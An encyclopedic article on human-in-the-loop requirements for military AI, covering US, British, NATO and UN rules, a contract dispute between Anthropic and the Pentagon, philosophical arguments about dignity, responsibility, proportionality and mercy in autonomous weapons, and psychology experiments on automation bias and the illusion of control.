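# Human-in-the-loop requirements for military AI: interfaces and cognitive biases

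## What a human in the loop is and what the rules require

In military usage, a human in the loop is a person who must approve each action of a weapon or targeting system before the system takes it. The loop, a term from control engineering, is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Armed forces automated parts of this cycle long ago. Homing missiles steer themselves, and some warships have guns that fire on incoming missiles faster than a sailor could give the order. Armed forces have since added artificial intelligence to the earlier steps. Software now detects vehicles and people in drone video, ranks them as possible targets and, in some weapons, completes the attack. Many governments and armed forces say a person must stay in charge of decisions to use lethal force, but they disagree on what that person must do and when, and on whether this should be a legal requirement.

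Whether a human in the loop does any good is partly a moral and legal question and partly an empirical one. Philosophers and lawyers can argue about what an attacker owes the people under attack, but learning how operators behave requires evidence, and the evidence is uneven. Laboratory experiments can isolate the cause of an error, usually with volunteers who risk nothing. Military simulations and design studies are closer to the real task but don't reproduce its stakes. Accident investigations document crews under real pressure, but only in a handful of cases that were investigated because something went wrong. Wartime reports describe current practice, often relying on anonymous sources or people with a stake in the matter.

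### From detection to strike

Suppose a drone is watching a road behind a front line. Its camera detects a warm shape under some trees, and an analyst or image software identifies it as a truck carrying a rocket launcher. The drone tracks the truck as it moves off, and a person or software then selects it, out of everything else on the road, as the target. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires several judgments before the attack. The attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and must take precautions. The last steps are the engagement, in which a weapon strikes the truck, and an assessment of the damage.

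A person can be involved at different points in this sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the everyday "loop" terms to the Pentagon policy categories in the right-hand column.

| Where the person stands | What the person does about the truck | Term in US policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | Sets limits in advance, such as the area, the hours, the types of target and the number of attacks | No separate term |
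| In the loop | Examines the truck and approves the attack, which otherwise does not happen | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches while the system attacks by itself, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, having no means to step in at the time | Autonomous |

Some of these boundaries are loose. Setting limits in advance can be combined with every other position, and for a weapon out of the loop it is the only human contribution besides the decision to launch. American policy also takes a broader view of "in the loop" than the phrase suggests. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and that single choice covers every tank in it. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a given model, does not count as such a group. A missile that finds its own way to a target after launch is still semi-autonomous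 if an operator picked the target.

A person on the loop is useful only if they have enough time to intervene. At a UN meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Describing someone as "on the loop" therefore does not establish that they have the time or information to judge anything. This concern underlies "meaningful human control", the much disputed standard that human involvement must be real and not only formal.

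### Weapons, advice and the errors people make with both

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Software that detects a truck in an image can be used in either system. It is part of an autonomous weapon if it passes the truck's position to a munition that attacks by itself, and it is decision support if it draws a box around the truck on an officer's screen.

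Decision-support software always has a person in the loop, at least on paper. An officer who receives a new recommendation every minute and approves nearly all of them still counts as the human in the loop, whatever the quality of the decisions. Much of the targeting software described in reports from recent wars is decision support, so the psychology of taking advice from machines matters as much as the engineering of weapons.

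The error that rule-writers mention most often is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The officer approves the strike because of the red box, although the picture shows a farm lorry. The European Union's AI Act is rare among statutes in naming this bias. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable users to be aware of the bias, but it exempts purely military systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, finds that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects a machine's advice although it is as good as or better than the alternative, as when the officer dismisses a correct warning that the truck is an ambulance. A commander wants calibrated reliance, which means following the advice to the degree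 that its accuracy in the situation justifies.

Three further biases can each distort an operator's judgment, and critics say each also explains part of the demand for a human in the loop. No established theory groups them, but they are discussed together here for these two reasons. The illusion of control is the belief that one influences an outcome more than one does. For example, an operator with a stop button may feel in control of a system that acts too fast to stop. The desire for predictability is the wish to foresee what an agent or machine will do, and the discomfort of being unable to. The moralisation of machines means treating a machine as something that can be moral, immoral or to blame. It is close to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as intentions or feelings to non-human things.

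### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Its central provision requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

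That phrase does not require a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper cited in a Congressional Research Service briefing, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of warfare. According to the briefing, human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. On that reading, a commander who studies an area, sets a time limit and releases a weapon to search for targets there could meet the standard without seeing any of them. Also according to the briefing, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, although press reports often claim it does.

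The directive requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it. Exempt classes include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and a recent defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit. A sufficiently reliable weapon could meet this safety goal with very little human involvement.

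The directive's rules on interfaces are more concrete than its rule on judgment. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators need training in the system's capabilities and limits. The directive lists faulty human-machine interaction as a possible cause of failure, but it does not name automation bias. The only bias it mentions is unintended bias in the AI itself.

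None of these requirements apply to decision-support systems, in which a person's whole job is to weigh a machine's advice. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", along with unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. It lists cuing potential targets to an operator and prioritizing them among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. The interface and training rules apply to those functions when they run inside a weapon, but not when they run on a headquarters computer that sends its list to a separate gun crew. The people involved are still bound by the law of war and by the Pentagon's general AI principles of 2020, which require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

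The January 2023 text was still the latest revision in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal law requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days. In July 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to the text's definitions. The Pentagon was pushing to put AI into weapons at the time, and there was still disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

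### British, NATO and nuclear wording

British policy is much the same, though worded differently. The government's 2022 paper on AI in defence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can take the form of real-time supervision or of setting the system's operating limits beforehand. In the United Nations debate of September 2026, the British delegate likewise described human mechanisms of control as one part of a broader set of controls and warned against focusing too narrowly on a single point in a weapon's life.

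NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, repeat the Pentagon's formula of appropriate "judgment and care" and add that clear human responsibility must apply. They cover AI in defence generally, including decision support, but are too general to establish whether a particular screen or button complies. The principle on bias addresses skewed applications and data sets, but not people's tendency to trust the applications too much.

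The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, goes further on this one point. It calls on states to train the personnel who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, so the clause applies to an officer reading a target list as well as to the operator of a weapon. The declaration is not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024.

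Governments have been firmest about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop", a phrase that Directive 3000.09 avoids, for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the American promise because it covers the decision but not the information that goes into it. An AI system could wrongly report an incoming attack to a human leader without violating the statement. The statement also included no way to check compliance.

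### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the difference between human judgment and a human in the loop became an issue in a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted the models available for all lawful purposes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted partly autonomous weapons and did not rule out fully autonomous ones permanently, but he objected that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved in the decision. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful uses the armed forces made of its product. When Anthropic held to its terms, the Pentagon designated the company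 a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

The two sides were closer on practice than their quarrel suggests, but they disagreed over who sets the limit. The limit in existing policy is loose. OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon, reached in the same period, barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires only room for human judgment, so this clause restricts less than it may appear to.

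### The UN negotiations

The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has met since 2017. From 2024 the group worked on a draft that the chair kept revising. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it: limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements; a bar on the system significantly changing the mission without human intervention; and a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction.

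Under most of these measures, people exercise control before the weapon is activated. Even the last measure could be met without anyone watching the weapon, for example if it destroyed itself after an hour.

Under the draft, states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", an item separate from bias in data sets. They should also provide understandable human-machine interfaces and train personnel in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the item on automation bias and asked states to discuss at which points the risk would arise. If a weapon needs no operator to pick its targets, nobody receives a recommendation to over-trust at the moment of the strike. The bias could still affect the commander who decides to activate the weapon, or a supervisor who sees no reason to stop it.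 The officer with the red box on the screen faces the bias most directly, but uses a system outside the draft's definition.

By the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the argument had narrowed to wording. The chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate supported the change because readers could take the older phrase to imply continuous human control over a running system. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to give effect to their judgment throughout the operation, calling it impossible in practice and contrary to the notion of autonomy. Bangladesh's delegate had the opposite concern, fearing that if people could exercise control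 "directly or indirectly", their involvement might become merely remote or procedural.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, took a position that partly supported both camps. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This is demanding because a commander can limit effects only by foreseeing them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had therefore urged states to keep the draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks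 and radars. That rule would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which may no longer be carrying them when a weapon strikes.

States adopted the group's report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment, but describes the text as significantly watered down. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had also pressed states to keep the language on preventing and mitigating bias. Neither its list of the cuts nor the chair's summary of the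 adopted text in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* mentions that language, so the December wording on automation bias is best read as a draft, not as agreed text.

Before delegates adopted the text without a vote, the chair said that the definition depends on a system's capability, whatever its designers' purpose, according to the UN transcript. A weapon with both a manual and an automatic mode would therefore seem to fall under the definition even while a person approves every shot. The chair also drew a distinction that closely resembles the Pentagon's. A weapon may fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves identified the particular formation it strikes, but the definition applies if they specify only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on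 the understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject and that Peru's ambassador had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that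 existing law already covers the technology. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

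## Moral and legal arguments for leaving the decision to a person

Philosophers and lawyers have debated for about two decades why a person should decide whether to use lethal force. Their main arguments concern the dignity of the people under attack, responsibility for deaths, the judgment that the law requires, and the chance that a soldier will hold fire. Most of them were writing about autonomous weapons, but their arguments are also relevant to decision-support systems whenever the person at the screen approves targets without really judging them.

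### Dignity

The dignity argument has three premises. Killing a person is permissible only if whoever makes the decision can grasp what that life is worth. A machine cannot grasp this. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, the machine makes the decision. It follows that killing people with such weapons is wrong, however accurate they are. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision whether to use force", even if it is more accurate than a human.

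The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes Heyns and rejects the third premise of the dignity argument. He argues that the people who chose a weapon's targeting rules made the decision to kill, and that the weapon only executes those rules. On this view, the argument anthropomorphises the weapon by treating it as a soldier with a defective mind.

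General rules still leave some choices to the machine, though. A programmer may choose to attack enemy soldiers, but the machine chooses which one. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) calls this second decision a "micro-choice", and nobody may be able to explain it afterwards. Leveringhaus compares it to a mortar crew firing at an enemy position. Which soldier dies depends on who happens to be standing there, and we don't usually think the crew has violated that soldier's dignity.

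The strongest reply to the dignity argument is that many accepted weapons would fail the same test. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range once a helicopter has released it. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people below. Leveringhaus concludes that either all such killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does. Anyone who holds the dignity argument must therefore also condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare. Some people would accept that, and Heller concedes that nobody can refute them, since one either accepts their premises or rejects them.

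Another version of the argument is that victims may find death by machine more terrifying. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen supports this claim with data on drone strikes in Yemen. But people operated those drones, so the data can't show that anyone fears an autonomous weapon more than a piloted one.

### Responsibility gaps

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons is unethical unless someone can answer for what they do. His premise is that killing in war is permissible only if some person is responsible for the deaths. Autonomous weapons will sometimes behave in ways that no programmer or commander could foresee or control, and it is unfair to blame people for such behaviour. Blaming the weapon is pointless because nobody can punish it. Some deaths would therefore fall into a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine's behaviour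 caused them and no person can fairly be held responsible.

The usual reply is that the people who build and release the weapon remain answerable for the risk they take. A commander may be unable to foresee a particular strike but knows that the weapon may behave unexpectedly. Leveringhaus finds it counterintuitive to excuse the commander when it does. States can also answer for harm. The United States compensated the people affected by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales's shooting rampage in Afghanistan, although Bales had left the base without authorisation and acted outside the chain of command.

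Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because a war crime requires intent, knowledge or, in some cases, recklessness. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The person who activated it may have known nothing of the flaw, while a programmer who had discovered it in testing could be guilty of aiding the crime. If nobody knew of the flaw, nobody is criminally responsible for the deaths. The same gap in responsibility exists when a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, because even a grossly negligent mistake of this kind is not a war crime. Heller therefore argues that the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make more of these unpunishable errors than soldiers do.

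The comparison works for criminal law, but Sparrow's premise is moral. After the ambulance strike, there is still a soldier who can explain the mistake and be disciplined for it. Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer, writes on the ICRC's blog that having someone accept responsibility for taking a life and be able to state their reasons is a minimal expression of respect. A human in the loop satisfies this only if they had reasons, and an officer who approved a strike because the software recommended it can offer little beyond that recommendation.

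### Legal judgment

Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, requires an attacker to estimate the military advantage and the civilian harm, then judge whether the harm is excessive for that advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that these judgments depend on context and that military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. There is no formula for weighing the loss of a town's water supply against the destruction of one tank and its crew of four. If a machine cannot make such judgments, the law requires a person to make them.

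Heller accepts part of this. Armed forces have methods for estimating civilian harm that engineers could program into a weapon. Military advantage is harder to estimate, and even Michael Schmitt, a lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, wrote in 2013 that machines were unlikely to assess it robustly in the near future. AI has improved enormously since then, but better perception and faster calculation don't settle how much a water supply is worth.

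One reply is that many attacks don't raise the question, because a weapon that hunts submarines in the open sea or intercepts missiles is unlikely to put civilians at risk. The stronger reply is that people also judge this badly. A cruise missile can be in the air for 15 minutes, during which civilians may arrive at the target, and many military lawyers doubt that soldiers can apply such a vague test.

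The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters requires less judgment than critics often suggest. A soldier in enemy uniform is normally a lawful target whatever that soldier is thinking, and raised hands or a white flag signal surrender. Recognising either mostly means identifying objects and gestures. Hard cases arise when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller grants that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing to show that the children are playing, a human is better equipped than a machine to understand the scene.

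The law also requires judgment when software only proposes targets, because the attacker still has a duty to verify them. Renato Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) examines this duty separately for the legal qualification of a target, its classification, and its identification or location. Separating these stages is useful because a check on one can be mistaken for a check on all of them. For example, an officer might confirm that a phone is in a particular house without confirming that its owner is a fighter.

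### Restraint and mercy

The law allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants almost anywhere and at any time, even when those combatants are asleep, but doesn't require them to. Leveringhaus argues that this freedom matters because killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and a person about to fire can refuse out of pity. A weapon with no person in the loop will carry out its program once it has selected someone, so removing the person takes away the last chance to revise a decision to kill.

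Michael Walzer, a theorist of just war, recounts a case from Anzio in the Second World War. British soldiers spotted a German soldier who was enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They scared him away instead of shooting. Their sergeant told them they should have killed him, since his comrades would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller accepts the sergeant's point that mercy towards one soldier can lead to more deaths later.

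Heller also doubts that soldiers show mercy often enough for it to be a strong argument. Figures from the Vietnam War indicate that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. By one estimate, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and compassion does little to protect a civilian whom a soldier has mistaken for a fighter. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order to kill civilians but may obey it, whereas engineers might be able to build a weapon that never fires on anyone it classifies as a civilian, whoever gives the order.

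Wilson defends emotion as a check on violence, and answers the objection that it makes people erratic by pointing out that AI is hard to explain and so no more predictable. This reply shows at most that people are as predictable as machines. Leveringhaus makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. A large enough fall in casualties could outweigh the loss of mercy, so the argument only raises the standard that autonomous weapons must meet. It is most persuasive for infantry, who can see the people they might spare, and hardly applies to a crew firing at a radar contact.

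### The idealised soldier

Heller's replies all argue that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and always acts as intended. Heller rewrites the toy-gun story to show how much this comparison assumes. The soldier is now a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, recently watched a close friend die, and comes across two fifteen-year-olds with realistic toy guns in the middle of a battle. To avoid killing them, the recruit must read the mother's face as frightened rather than angry, recognise the game, infer that nobody is attacking, and lower the weapon in time.

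Experience may do little to reduce cognitive biases. In a 1993 study of air defence officers, Bruce Perrin and colleagues found that participants ignored base rates (how common each possibility is to begin with) and gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

The person supervising a weapon has these limits too, and can also trust the machine too much or too little. Heller therefore prefers what the engineer Mary Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". In this approach, people choose lawful kinds of target and establish that the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers would. They do this before any fighting starts, when they have time to think and are not under fire.

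Heller is right to complain about idealised soldiers but comes close to idealising the machine. The article's evidence for machine recognition includes a company's system that sorted photos of consumer goods with about 95% accuracy and a commercial detector that did about as well on certain types of gun. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, where the enemy hides and uses decoys. Image recognition has improved since, but Heller's case needs a comparison of real soldiers and real weapons under the same conditions, which the article doesn't provide.

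People who certify a weapon have more time than its operator does, but they know less about the attack. Proportionality can depend on who is near the target at the time.

### Control without anyone watching

Commanders can make up for some of that missing knowledge by restricting where and when a weapon operates. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) describes an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or release it at night, when tanks are still operating but farmers are not working. The commander can also upload markings that it must never attack, or require several sensors to agree before it fires. If the commander decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map grid square, each hit on such a vehicle carries out that decision,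 even though nobody is watching.

Wood concludes that some weapons that operate without a person in or on the loop are permissible and can be under meaningful human control, provided that users act in good faith and understand the weapon's limits, and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field. A rule that people must directly control every attack would also prohibit existing missile defences, many of which work without a person in or on the loop.

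A weapon that is under control in this sense can still cause terrible outcomes. If the weapon destroys a bulldozer and kills its driver, Wood still counts it as controlled, just as a soldier controls a grenade thrown into a building where civilians might be sheltering. Proof that a weapon was under control therefore does not show that using it was right.

Leveringhaus is less confident about limits set in advance, arguing that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, so releasing them is reckless in many of the places where states have recently fought. It is also unclear how anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas. Wood and Leveringhaus could probably agree about releasing such weapons in an empty desert. In populated areas, much depends on how long the commander's assumptions remain true, since a prediction that a field will be empty may be reliable for tonight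 but not for next month.

Wood is more suspicious of some decision-support systems than of autonomous weapons. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits, while an officer who receives a stream of recommendations may just defer to them. Wood calls software used in this way "will-offloading". On this account, the officer can have less control than the commander, even though the officer approves every strike.

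### Tracking and tracing

If a person's place in the loop doesn't settle who is in control, another test is needed. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions, based on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control their actions when these result from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

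The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that it always be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who had a proper moral understanding of what the system was doing.

Suppose software marks a truck on a road as a rocket launcher. An officer watches live video of it for several minutes, knowing that the software sometimes confuses launchers with farm trucks. Some children climb onto the truck, and the officer calls off the strike. This arrangement passes both tests because the children's presence changed the outcome, and the outcome traces back to an officer who understood the situation.

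Now suppose the officer remains in the loop but sees only one still image for ten seconds, knows nothing about the software's errors, and approves the strike. Children who arrive after the camera took the picture make no difference to the outcome, so tracking fails. Tracing also fails, unless someone else in the chain understood both the software's weakness and the danger of using it this way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant on a battlefield. Wood objects that the law requires people, not their weapons, to do this reasoning. A thermostat can't detect that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warmer room, but its owner still controls it and has simply failed to think of the visitor.

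The disagreement shrinks if the tracking condition applies to the weapon, the limits on its use and its crew together. An anti-tank weapon released for an hour over an empty desert doesn't need to recognise a farmer, because its users have chosen a place where there aren't any. The same weapon would fail the condition over farmland at harvest time.

### How the technology changes the person

These accounts mostly take the person as given and focus on how to connect that person to the machine. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz objects that the technology also shapes the person who is supposed to control it. One example is ATLAS, a US Army project for ground vehicles that aimed to let crews find and engage targets three times faster than by hand. The operator chooses from a list of "objects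 of interest" that the software has already drawn up, and the system is meant to make that choice quick.

When people have to decide quickly, they tend to think automatically and overlook doubt and missing evidence. They also tend to credit an opaque machine with expertise and intentions, and they can't easily tell what the software has learned. Schwarz cites an image network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves in its training pictures were usually on snow. An operator who saw only its answers would have had little reason to suspect this. Schwarz fears that people who work this way may gradually lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing.

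If Schwarz is right, adding a person to a fast system is a poor remedy, although Schwarz still values meaningful human control as a legal minimum. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, since much of it comes from research on automation in general. The claim that outcomes are "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions" is too strong, because people also reject good advice from machines. Schwarz also predicts a loss of moral skill but does not measure it.

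### When every strike is lawful

Even if an officer examines every recommendation with care and approves only lawful strikes, the lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that the software could still make war far more destructive. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises their reasoning. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require an army to attack all of them. Armies have often held back, sometimes for moral or tactical reasons and sometimes because they lacked the capacity to do more. Software that finds targets quickly increases that capacity, so destruction can rise towards the legal maximum without a single unlawful attack.

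Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. The system would produce 18,250 targets in a year, about 180 times as many. The rule of proportionality offers little protection because it weighs the harm and advantage of each attack separately. If each strike were proportionate and expected to kill one civilian, the rule would permit all 18,250 strikes.

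Shany and Shereshevsky consider stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. One option is to presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, and another is to allow civilian harm only in strikes on high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets are difficult to define and that a stricter rule might encourage the defending side to hide among civilians.

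Requiring an officer to examine each target properly might also limit destruction by slowing approvals, even if the officer's judgment is no better than the software's. An officer who needs 20 minutes per target can approve at most 24 in an eight-hour shift. An army could get around this limit by hiring more officers or shortening the review.

Shereshevsky presents all this as theory, not an empirical finding. Where two sides hate each other, an army without the software might still attack everything it could find. A related worry is that sparing one's own soldiers makes it easier to go to war. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can establish whether a particular weapon leads to more wars, since nobody can observe the same history without it.

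### Which arguments an experiment can test

Some of these arguments would collapse if machines made fewer mistakes than people, and others would not.

| Argument | Does it depend on people deciding better? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | No | A reason to reject the premise that the killer must grasp the value of a life |
| Responsibility | No | A showing that commanders and designers can fairly answer for unforeseen harm |
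| Legal judgment | Yes | Evidence that machines, or people following their advice, apply the law at least as well |
| Mercy | Partly | Evidence that soldiers rarely show mercy, or that it costs more lives than it saves |
| Volume of lawful targets | No | Strike records showing that armies with the software attack no more than they otherwise would |

The legal-judgment argument is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers can give people the same targets with and without AI advice and count the errors. The mercy argument is partly testable, because one reason to value mercy is that it saves lives. The other reason is that a decision to kill should remain open to refusal, which does not depend on error rates. The volume argument makes a factual claim about how armies behave, but testing it would require records from real wars.

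Experiments cannot settle whether a killer must understand the value of a life, or whether someone must answer for every death. Surveys can measure whom people blame, but not who deserves blame. Even the arguments that don't depend on people making better decisions than machines require that people actually make the decision. An experiment could test how much an officer understands about a truck after looking at a still image for ten seconds. If the officer understands almost nothing, the dignity argument gives no reason to put that officer in the loop, even if the officer feels in control.

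## Experiments on the illusion of control

An officer can feel in control of a strike while having almost no influence over it. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1970s, mostly with lotteries, dice and coin tosses, because they know that players have no influence over the outcome. Later experiments used forecasting software and automated flight controls, which are closer to the officer's situation.

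### Langer's lotteries

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer published six experiments in *The Illusion of Control*. In the best known, office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people picked their own card. The experimenter gave another 26 people a card matching one that someone in the first group had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 for it on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

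Another experiment varied involvement instead of choice. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days, while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered everyone the chance to swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their old ticket, compared with 32% in the second. *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) points out that people under this illusion may turn down a better option.

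Langer argued that people confuse chance with skill. If a game of chance has features that normally go with skill, people behave as if their ability mattered. Langer named four such features: choice, familiarity (including practice), active involvement and competition. For instance, in a game where the higher card won, men bet more against a nervous opponent in a badly fitting jacket than against a confident, well-dressed one.

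Early success seems to have a similar effect. Langer and Jane Roth rigged 30 coin tosses so that every participant guessed 15 correctly, but the correct guesses came mostly early for some, mostly late for others, and evenly for the rest. When asked how many of another 100 tosses they would guess correctly, the early group expected 54, the even group 51, and the late group 49.

These differences are small, and *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) identifies a problem with how Langer interpreted such results. Langer defined the illusion as expecting success more often than the odds justify, but compared the groups only with each other. When other researchers repeated the coin experiment and compared the answers with the 50 expected by chance, the early winners were not significantly above it, while the late winners were significantly below. Langer also never asked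 participants how much control they thought they had.

### How large the effect is

A 1996 meta-analysis by Presson and Benassi, which combined the results of many experiments, found smaller effects when experiments asked people directly about their control than when they inferred people's sense of control from bets or predictions. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), another meta-analysis, estimated the average effect at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75. If that figure is in standard deviations, as is usual, the average person exposed to one of the triggers scored higher than about 73% of people who were not. But the experiments measured such different things that they may not all concern the same phenomenon.

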